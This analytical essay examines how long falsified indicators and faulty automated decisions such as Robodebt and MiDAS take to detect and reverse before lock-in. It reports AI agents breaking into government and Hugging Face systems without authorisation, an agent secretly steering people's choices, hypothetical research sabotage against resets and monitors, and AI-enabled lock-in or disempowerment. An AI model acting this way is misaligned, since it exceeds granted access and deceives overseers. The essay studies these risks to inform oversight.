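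The agent got into the portal within about an hour, and Services Australia received its first warning 83 days later, roughly 2,000 times as long. OpenAI found the breach only by going back through billions of evaluation and training runs. It then waited almost a month before emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

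Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", because the files held aggregate statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The delay matters more as an example of what can happen when nobody is watching for a problem as it occurs.

Early warnings are also easy to misread. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from agents under evaluation in May 2026, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how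 its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The delay was in attribution, as at Wirecard, but lasted about two months instead of years.

The companies' normal timetables are less alarming than the Medicare case but slower than the September alert. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, so it catches a harmful action after it has happened. OpenAI expects staff to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. Anthropic says people almost always complete their reviews within a week of the transcript. At the volume calculated above, its agents produce another 50 to 100 million transcripts during that week.

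A sudden surge of flags could lengthen these times. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that generates 5,000 flags for reviewers who handle 50 a week, so clearing them would take 100 weeks. They acknowledge that a company would speed up in an emergency. The calculation also assumes that a person must read every flag. Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times that 5,000 in an ordinary week, and software filters out nearly all of them.

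These incidents are evidence of how fast machines act and how long people take to notice and intervene, but none involved a falsified indicator of how society is doing. The two market episodes began with false news about events, and the agents' incidents involved unauthorised access. OpenAI also had the advantage of owning the machines and having records of what its agents did, whereas a regulator investigating false accounts usually starts with much less access and information.

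### Which decisions AI systems make alone

A trading program's order binds its owner as soon as the exchange matches it with another order. Banks' software declines suspicious card payments without human approval, and some welfare agencies have let programs claim money back from recipients. Inside AI companies, agents write and run code, and monitors can block individual actions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the overall direction.

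Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no AI system at the company yet designs and develops its successor entirely on its own.

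People still decide whether to start the largest training runs and whether to release a model. Anthropic is considering a rule that would reserve certain decisions for people, but it hasn't said which ones. People also make most of the decisions that depend directly on public indicators. Committees set interest rates, legislatures pass budgets, and governments join currency unions. An AI system may draft the advice, but a falsified inflation figure can't change the central bank's rate until a committee that meets every few weeks acts on it. Bond prices, by contrast, can react within a second of the figure's publication.

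The person who signs may not really be deciding, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that an AI agent was secretly favouring. That figure is high enough to take seriously, but how much of it reflects the agent's influence depends on what people would have chosen without the agent. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. Users who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention.

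A government official who approved 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 58 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a summary but not to check the harvest figure behind it against the mills' records. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a problem and stop a decision "while intervention can still alter the outcome". By that definition, the official would have little control, despite formal authority over all 500 recommendations.

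### Why fast decisions need not mean fast outcomes

Much of what public indicators measure changes slowly, however quickly anyone decides. Concrete needs weeks to reach its design strength, wheat needs months to ripen, and an experiment that looks for a drug's effects after two years takes at least two years. Institutional procedures also take time. A bill goes through committees and votes, a court hears both sides, and voters wait for the next election. Even if an AI system picks a railway route in a second, people still have to buy the land, dig the tunnels and lay the track.

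Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the slow steps matter. If a share *p* of the total time can be made *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a railway takes ten years from proposal to opening, and decisions take up one of those years, so *p*, the share of time spent on decisions, is 0.1. Even if AI made the decisions instantly, the railway would still take nine years, which is only 1.11 times as fast. Inspectors, journalists and rival contractors would have those nine years to discover that the passenger forecasts were false.

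Slow data also limit how often AI systems have reason to make new decisions. A program that constantly rereads the consumer price index gets no new information between monthly releases. It may make many decisions when a figure comes out, but then has no new data to act on until the next one. Resources also run out. A bank can lend only so much against its capital, and a country can export the same wheat only once, whether officials approve the sales over a year or a program approves them in an hour.

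Even AI research, which depends relatively little on physical work, has sped up much less than the amount of agent labour might suggest. The independent evaluator METR, as summarised by Globaia, thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, mainly AI that helps human researchers. Agents now write more than 90% of the company's code, so much of what limits further speed-up must be something other than writing code.

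Researchers disagree about how strong this brake is. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that progress would much more than double if staff worked 40 times as fast. Its own guess is that a fivefold acceleration would be enough, and it reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold. In all of these estimates, overall progress speeds up less than the work does.

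The bottleneck argument is strongest where the slow step is physical, such as waiting for wheat to ripen. But a step that is slow because a person has to approve something will last only as long as people want to keep it, and they have reasons to drop it. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session with that split, the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. Doubling the agent's speed saves 10 minutes, while halving the wait saves 40 and cuts the session to an hour. Removing the rest of the wait cuts it to 20 minutes, which is three times faster again. One person can supervise several sessions at once, so a waiting agent doesn't always mean delayed work. Still, removing the last human steps speeds up the work most, which is why Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into doing so.

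Some outcomes have no slow step. A payment can arrive within seconds, and OpenAI's agents could settle a mathematical problem in 88 hours because a computer could check the proof and nobody had to build anything. In other cases the outcome is slow but the commitment is quick. The railway may take nine years to build, but the government owes the contractors money from the day it signs the contract, and a program could draft and sign it on the afternoon the false passenger forecast comes out.

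## How decisions become hard to reverse

Suppose a program signs the railway contract on the afternoon the false passenger forecast comes out, and an auditor exposes the forecast a year later. The government may still be able to stop the project cheaply, or it may have no sensible choice but to finish it. Outcomes can be hard to reverse in three different degrees:

- An outcome is slow to reverse if undoing it takes time but little else. A parliament can repeal a bad rule about train fares, but the hearings and votes may take months.
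- It is costly to reverse if somebody has to pay to undo it. The government can cancel the contract and compensate the builders.
- It is locked in if people want to undo it but have no remedy, or none at a cost they can bear.

A project that should never have been started can become worth finishing once enough money has been spent on it. Suppose a railway costs €10 billion, and a false forecast put its benefits at €12 billion when they are really €6 billion. The government would not have started the project if it had known the true figure. But once it has spent more than €4 billion, the remaining work costs less than the €6 billion in benefits, so finishing is the better choice. If spending is spread evenly over nine years, the government reaches that point after about 3.6 years.

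A cancellation fee brings the lock-in date forward. With a fee of €1 billion, finishing becomes the better choice after €3 billion of spending, or 2.7 years. With a fee of €4 billion, the project is locked in practically from the day the contract is signed. The calculation assumes a half-built railway is worth nothing, so these dates are somewhat too early if the government could sell the land.

### How an error outlasts its correction

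Mechanisms other than sunk spending can also keep a mistaken outcome in place. Several affected the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the US state of Michigan used to process unemployment claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, most of them wrongly.

Physical loss is the simplest way a decision becomes hard to reverse. A country that exported its wheat because of a false harvest figure can buy more if another country has a surplus and the ships arrive in time, but the new wheat can't help anyone who has already starved.

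Courts and governments also make some decisions final on purpose, so that people can plan around them. The European Commission treated Greece's entry to the euro as final. Time limits have a similar effect. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people MiDAS had wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those from whom the state first took money on or after a certain date, Michigan Public reported. One woman objected at the final hearing because the settlement excluded her claim, but the judge approved it, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

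A third obstacle is that other people build their work around a system and come to depend on it. Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, but workers and employers went on using the software. The state did not sign a contract for a replacement until April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Sets Nov. 9 Launch for New Unemployment System* (2026) gave 9 November 2026 as the date for moving benefits to the new system, after which the state would retire the old one. The state removed the harmful function in less than two years, but replacing the rest of the software was scheduled to take about eleven more. Because the harm ended when that function was removed, dependence matters most when nobody can separate the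 faulty part from the rest.

Dependence is stronger when many organisations have to change together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A company that changes its gauge alone can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours, so each may keep a gauge that all of them dislike. But an outside shock or a law can make them all change at once. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and one standard replaced them after the Union won the Civil War.

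Correcting a figure also requires someone who knows what it should have been. After Argentina's government dismissed the head of its price index, an honest record of prices survived because outsiders had kept their own. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the computer's fraud findings. The lack of evidence probably helped the people who appealed. But when the accused have to prove their innocence, missing records make a mistake harder to correct. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people who couldn't explain a gap between two income figures were treated as owing a debt by default, so anyone who had thrown away old payslips was at a disadvantage.

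False data can also continue to affect models trained on them. Suppose a program that estimates harvests from satellite images was trained on ten years of official reports, and the ministry overstated the harvest by a fifth in five of those years. If the program gives each year equal weight, it will overestimate harvests by about a tenth. Publishing the correct figures doesn't change the program, which may flag honest reports as suspiciously low until someone retrains it. A second program trained on the first one's estimates would inherit the error even if it used none of the ministry's figures.

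This mechanism is plausible but has much less evidence than the others. Jedlička suggests that early choices of training data may leave "foundational imprints" on later AI systems, but doesn't measure any. The nearest observation comes from Wang and colleagues' audit of self-improving agents, in which tampered code often survived into later versions. In most cases, retraining would probably be expensive but possible, as long as developers know which data went into which model.

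Finally, an error can enrich or empower the people who would have to correct it. MIRS reported that the Michigan agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and people connected the growth to MiDAS and its fraud findings. The money gave the state a reason not to look for a correction, though this doesn't prove that it delayed one.

### Robodebt: what refunds could and couldn't repair

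The Australian government ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes its central rule, income averaging. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

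Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would correctly have reported A$2,000 a fortnight and then zero. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

Using this rule, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by reducing their later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

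Slow detection caused little of the delay. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many cases. The judge in the 2026 settlement thought the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

The government then withdrew the debts and promised to refund the A$751 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The settlement in June 2021 added A$112 million, which would be just under A$300 for each person who had paid. Settlements normally end a dispute for good, but in 2022 the government set up a royal commission, an official inquiry that made thousands of documents public. Many were new to the victims' lawyers and supported a claim that officials had known the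 scheme was unlawful or had not cared.

Two victims applied in 2024 for permission to appeal. In June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 orders with the consent of both sides and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The first settlement was legally final, but it was reopened after five years because the documents had survived and the government agreed. If officials had destroyed the documents, it would probably still stand.

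Settlement payments are also slow. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Claims that need individual assessment will be paid from mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

Money can't repair the worst of the harm. Some people went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The new settlement has a category for people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. It caps compensation for a claimant's own psychiatric illness at A$50,000. The judge said that no sum could be adequate. The government also lost money. It had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The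 New Daily puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

### MiDAS: how many accusations were wrong

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with averages. It had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of one batch of reversed fraud findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases that the accused had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those findings. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of those. In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings.

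Findings with human involvement were wrong less often, but more than two in five were still wrong. The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start, so the difference in error rates doesn't reliably measure how much the investigators helped. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but hadn't intended to cheat, and the computer had wrongly treated the overpayment as fraud.

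In 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. A later settlement gave $20 million to about 3,000 people, almost nine years after they had sued. Carr reports that in the meantime some of the accused lost their homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt or had their cars repossessed. Many used their refunds to pay the lawyers who had fought the accusation. Some were still failing credit checks in 2024, because a refund from the agency doesn't repair a credit history.

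| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed on review |
| Time until stopped | 4 years and 4 months | 1 year and 10 months |
| Refunds | About A$751 million promised | More than $20.8 million |
| Further compensation | A$112 million, then A$475 million | $20 million |
| Harm that remained | Deaths, mental illness, hardship | Lost homes, bankruptcies, damaged credit |

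In both cases, the agencies applied faulty rules to wages that were usually real, so neither case involved a falsified indicator. The royal commission did find that the proposal sent to Australia's cabinet falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change, but that statement misdescribed a policy, not a statistic. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how long falsification can go undetected. They are better evidence of what happens after automated decisions turn out to be wrong, because a family that has lost its house is in much the same position whether somebody forged the data or misread them. Repayment may have been easier than after a fraud, because both groups of victims could sue a government with money, whereas Wirecard's shareholders face an insolvent company.

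### Institutions that AI could make permanent

Judges, lawyers and a public inquiry eventually reversed much of what Robodebt had done. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more resistant to such pressure. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

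Their argument has three steps:

1. AI systems could store a detailed account of an institution's values, or even the minds of people who hold them, without losing information.
2. AI systems could run the institution in place of people, whose loyalties shift. If a system's values drifted, the institution could reset it to an earlier copy.
3. If most of the world's military and economic powers supported the institution, it could defend itself against anyone who wanted to change it.

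The storage step relies on digital error correction, which preserves mistaken values as reliably as wise ones. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each bit and goes with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the storage and defence steps solid and are less certain about the step in which AI systems run the institution. Storage has the best evidence because engineers already use error correction. The other two steps are conjectures about institutions nobody has built. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible, but do not claim that people are likely to build them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, however, calls AGI-enforced institutions and other sources of lasting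 path dependence "fairly likely" within our lifetimes, although its author is not confident that they will occur.

A permanent institution could also correct its false beliefs about the world, because its AI systems would have to keep learning facts to pursue their goals. They could accept a corrected harvest figure without changing their values. False indicators are dangerous mainly because they could help the wrong group gain control or persuade people to build such an institution. Exposing the falsehood afterwards would not remove the group or the institution.

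### A century of decisions in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Many hard-to-reverse decisions, such as those about new weapons or the control of space resources, would then come in quick succession. Human thought and institutional timetables would not speed up to match.

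They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. If checking stayed as slow as before, much more would also change before an error was detected. It took 13 months to measure the error in Argentina's inflation index, and at ten times today's pace, almost eleven years' worth of technological change would happen in that time.

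They also show how a brief advantage could become permanent. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that is three times as large as its rival stays three times as large if both grow at the same rate. Suppose instead that growth itself accelerates, so that an economy's size after *t* periods is e^(t²), and one country is a single period ahead. The ratio between the two economies is then

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

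which is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one period and 150 after two. If a country or company gained its head start by means of a false figure, exposing the figure two periods later would leave it 150 times as large as its rival.

The formula is a toy example, and the tenfold acceleration is a forecast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is closer to a doubling, and only for progress on well-specified tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to improve human reasoning overall, partly by checking facts and arguments, which would shorten some of the lags that make fast decisions dangerous.

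### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Lock-in may not require a dramatic event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies through many small steps that each seem reasonable. They reason as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
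2. A less visible reason is that these systems need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, companies and governments lose much of their reason to serve them.
4. Competition punishes anyone who holds back, and changes in one area speed up changes in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI, for instance, can press for laws that favour more of it.
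5. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, and the loss could be "effectively irreversible".

Even accurate indicators might not give a warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly while less and less of its output serves human needs. GDP would be correct and pass every consistency check, but it would no longer track how well people were doing.

Some evidence supports the premise about dependence. Workers have received a fairly stable share of US GDP, around 60%, for over a century, and rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. The conclusion is conjecture, because no society has yet stopped needing its people. Even if the premise is right, a government could tax AI companies and share out the money, and voters have an obvious reason to demand this while they still have power.

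Jedlička's main objection is that such scenarios leave out resistance, with plenty of feedback that makes things worse and hardly any that slows them down. In the past, people who lost work to machines organised, as when English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and affected workers today are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

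These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a government that defeats a revolt can become more entrenched. The machine-breakers' employers also still needed workers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment and warns that past recoveries may reflect luck. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will organise while employers and governments still depend on them.

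### Entrenched systems that people have dismantled

Reversal has been more common historically than the term "lock-in" implies. Australia abandoned Robodebt despite its promised savings, and Michigan is replacing MiDAS. Much stronger systems have also fallen. Finnveden and colleagues point out that Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and that Japan, which had long suppressed guns almost completely, rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Kulveit and colleagues also write that past systems eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs.

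These cases and the obstacles from sunk costs, legal finality and lost records have been observed, but the idea that AI could remove the usual causes of collapse is still a conjecture. Finnveden and colleagues list these causes as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours different values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, and an automated army might not mutiny.

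Past collapses are therefore weaker evidence about a state run mostly by AI systems than about one that uses AI but still employs people. Robodebt happened in the second kind of state. Its victims could appeal to human tribunal members, sue in a human court and give evidence to an inquiry, but the scheme still continued for about five years after its first legal warning.

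## When exposure comes too late: combining the delays

People can still correct an outcome that rests on a false figure if they expose the figure and act on the evidence before lock-in. If *D* is the detection lag, *R* the response lag and *L* the time to lock-in, the condition is

D + R < L

The railway with the false passenger forecast reaches lock-in after about 43 months. If an auditor exposes the forecast after 12 months and parliament takes another 12 to cancel the project, work stops in month 24 and the government saves most of the money. If the cancellation fee were €4 billion, *L* would be close to zero and no auditor could expose the forecast in time.

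Each decision has its own *L*, so the same exposure can come in time for some decisions and too late for others. World Bank staff reported the altered *Doing Business* data 32 months after the first false figure, and the Bank halted the series about two months later. That was soon enough to stop the edition due in month 36 but too late to affect the negotiations over the Bank's capital, which had ended in month 6.

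The evidence has to convince people by month *L* − *R*, which is month 31 for the railway. An auditor who proves in month 35 that the forecast was false may still get the officials dismissed, but parliament will cancel the project too late.

### The same comparison in physical security

Engineers who design security for buildings and nuclear material have compared these times for decades. Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, states the rule as P > D + R, where P is how long a barrier holds. In his example, a jewellery shop's window gives no protection. The alarm takes only about a second, but the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so robbers who finish in 120 seconds get away.

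*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presents a method from Sandia Laboratories in the United States that combines detection, communication, delay and response times to calculate the probability that guards interrupt an intruder in time. Users could run it on a programmable pocket calculator.

The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, uses something like *L* to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material. This is the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, which the agency's safeguards glossary estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. But the glossary's "detection time" can extend to the end of the state's path to the material, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still leave governments no time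 to act.

*L* for public decisions is usually a rough guess, because nobody can run a currency union or an export policy several times to see when it becomes irreversible. A company that makes safes, by contrast, can measure how long a drill takes to get through the door.

### A simple model

The following model is invented, with numbers chosen to show how the delays interact. It treats *D* and *L* as random and *R* as fixed. Detection and lock-in each have their own chance of happening, which stays the same every month, so the waiting times follow exponential distributions, with averages of *d* months for detection and *l* months for lock-in.

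1. Detection happens at a rate of 1/*d* per month and lock-in at a rate of 1/*l*. The chance that detection comes first is therefore l/(l + d).
2. The outcome then has to stay reversible for another *R* months. Since the monthly chance of lock-in never changes, the probability of this is e^(−R/l), however long detection took.
3. Multiplying the two gives the result.

chance of acting in time = e^(−R/l) × l/(l + d)

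| Mean time to lock-in, *l* | Mean detection lag, *d* | Response lag, *R* | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 6 months | 12 months | 74% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 12 months | 29% |
| 12 months | none | 12 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 40% |
| 12 months | 6 months | none | 67% |

Fairly slow institutions act in time in about three cases out of four when lock-in takes five years on average, but in only one case out of four when it takes one year. In the one-year case, halving the detection lag helps very little, and even instant detection helps less than halving the response lag would.

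That is mostly because the response lag in this example is twice as long as the detection lag. At Wirecard, by contrast, exposure took more than four years and the insolvency filing followed nine days later. With *d* at 50 months, *R* at 9 days and *l* at 60 months, the chance of acting in time is 54%. Halving *d* raises it to 70%, while halving *R* adds almost nothing.

The model assumes that every falsification eventually comes to light, which is too optimistic. If only a third do, Dyck and colleagues' best estimate for large American companies, the first two results in the table fall from 74% to 25% and from 25% to 8%.

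The constant monthly chance of lock-in is also a strong assumption, because many real decisions become final on a fairly predictable date. The chance of acting in time would be above 99.9% if lock-in always came at exactly 60 months, but zero if it always came at exactly 12 months, because the response alone takes 12 months. A predictable date makes the difference in this chance between slow and fast lock-in even larger.

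Finally, the model treats *D* and *L* as independent. A falsifier who can choose how much to distort the figures affects both.

### Why a higher tempo makes the same delay more expensive

The condition measures delay in months, but the damage depends on how many decisions people or machines make during that time. Christiano makes this explicit by defining a setting as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only a system's average behaviour over a long period counts. In such a setting, developers can let the system make mistakes, collect the results and retrain it.

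Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate Christiano's target. The system's regret, meaning how much worse it does in total than a system with the right aims, should stay within

O(ρk√T)

- *T* is the total number of decisions.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can change the total value achieved.
- *k* is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results of a given one.
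- O(…) means "at most some constant times".

Dividing by *T* gives an average regret per decision of about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system keeps running. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before any retraining takes effect.

Because *k* is a number of decisions, it depends on both the calendar delay and the tempo. Suppose a program grants export licences, a wrong licence costs at most €1,000, and retraining takes 30 days. At 100 licences a day, *k* is 3,000 and the program can lose up to €3 million before the first correction. With the same 30-day delay, granting 10,000 licences a day raises *k* to 300,000 and the possible loss to €300 million.

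This holds only if each decision has as much at stake as before. If officials merely split each large licence into a hundred small ones, ρ falls as *k* rises and their product stays the same.

Christiano's formula is quite loose for long delays. Over a year at 100 licences a day, *T* is 36,500 and ρk√T is about €573 million with the constant set to one. Even if the program got every licence wrong, it would lose only €36.5 million that year, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative only after *k*² decisions, which would take about 246 years at this pace.

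A better result exists for problems with convex losses, which roughly means that the losses curve like a bowl with no misleading dips. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) studies systems that keep making decisions while they wait for feedback on earlier ones. It also measures delay by the number of decisions made in the meantime. If the delay is always *k* decisions, the best possible guarantee for convex losses over *T* decisions grows like √(T(k + 1)).

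We can derive this rate by splitting the decisions among *k* + 1 separate learners that take turns. Each learner receives the feedback on its last decision before its next turn, so none of them experiences any delay. Each makes T/(k + 1) decisions and has a regret of about the square root of that number, so their total regret is about √(T(k + 1)).

For the export program, again with the constant set to one, this comes to about €10 million in the first year, or 29% of the most it could lose. At 10,000 licences a day, it comes to about €1 billion, also 29% of the maximum. The higher tempo makes the stakes a hundred times larger but doesn't change the share lost to delay.

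Whether that matters depends on how much loss the institution can survive. Suppose the export agency has reserves of €50 million and every licence is wrong. At 100 licences a day, the reserves last 500 days, so a correction after 30 days comes in time. At 10,000 a day, they last five days, and the same correction comes 25 days too late. The higher tempo has shortened *L* without changing *D* or *R*.

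Buhl and colleagues make a similar comparison, but count bad actions instead of days. In their hypothetical case, an AI agent does research in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and then its developers reset everything. Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research, and whether it could take that many before the reset. If sabotage needs 50 bad actions and an agent with a 0.1% error rate takes 10,000 actions, the expected number of bad actions is only 10. But the calculation fails if separate runs can coordinate, because their errors then add up across resets.

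### When the low-stakes guarantee fails

Retraining corrects a system only if the feedback is true. Buhl and colleagues state the target for a perfect training objective and add a term for an imperfect one, giving O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of decisions that remain wrong after training. The added term grows in proportion to *T*, so the average loss per decision never falls below about ρε′.

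A falsified indicator is a particularly bad case of this. If the harvest figure is too high, the program's excessive export licences look like successes and retraining reinforces them. The relevant latency is then the whole of *D* + *R*, rather than the 30 days of retraining. At 100 licences a day, a detection lag of six months and a response lag of twelve raise *k* from 3,000 to about 55,000, and the possible loss before correction from €3 million to €55 million.

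The guarantee also fails if one decision can do irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most guarantees of this kind assume people can recover from every mistake. These guarantees allow any number of serious mistakes, as long as average regret shrinks towards zero.

That average can be very misleading. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions, each with a 1/√T chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk shrinks as *T* grows, from 1% per decision for 10,000 decisions to 0.1% for a million. But the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is only about e^(−√T), which is practically zero for 10,000 decisions (e^(−100)) and even smaller for a million.

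Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal. The *total* extra risk, compared with a human mentor whom the system can consult, should go to zero. They prove that in general this is impossible unless the system keeps asking for help at a steady rate. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and advice given in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, the system can meet this goal while asking less and less often, and become almost as safe as the mentor.

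Falsified indicators weaken this remedy, because being as safe as the mentor doesn't help much if the mentor believes the false figure. An official who thinks the granaries are full will also approve the exports. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which applies the same standard to lasting changes in a system's environment, also notes that people can observe whether a catastrophe has happened but not how probable one was. A system can therefore take terrible risks for years and still have a perfect record.

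Two further conditions concern the training itself. The proofs cover convex losses, which large neural networks do not have. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, because difficulties in training would affect well-behaved and badly behaved systems alike, but this is unproven. Developers must also remain able to retrain the systems. The setting is not low-stakes if the systems can corrupt the training process or seize resources quickly.

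### The conflict between stealth and speed

The objection from delay is much weaker if a falsifier cannot be both hard to detect and quick to cause lock-in. Staying hidden requires small distortions, which usually take a long time to add up to anything irreversible. Large distortions work faster but are easier to notice.

The IAEA plans separately for these two strategies. In a *protracted* diversion, a state removes small amounts of material until it has a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. In an *abrupt* diversion, it takes that much at once. Inspectors can find signs of protracted diversion by balancing the accounts for a whole period, and signs of abrupt diversion by inspecting between balances. A state may also hide a diversion in the gap between measured and recorded stocks, much as the wheat ministry hides its distortions in honest error.

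With one false alarm allowed every 120 months, the wheat ministry can misreport at most about 84,000 tonnes on average before the alarm. Suppose a food shortage becomes unavoidable once the country has exported 200,000 tonnes too much, and that exports match the false figures. Then no monthly amount of misreporting would bring excess exports to 200,000 tonnes within the average time to an alarm.

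But an alarm doesn't stop the exports. If people take another 12 months to investigate and act, and the ministry carries on in the meantime, the results are very different.

| Wheat added each month | Mean time to alarm | Total at the alarm | Total 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 65 months | 65,000 tonnes | 77,000 tonnes |
| 2,500 tonnes | 33 months | 84,000 tonnes | 114,000 tonnes |
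| 5,000 tonnes | 16 months | 80,000 tonnes | 140,000 tonnes |
| 10,000 tonnes | 6.4 months | 64,000 tonnes | 184,000 tonnes |
| 30,000 tonnes | 1.2 months | 35,000 tonnes | 395,000 tonnes |

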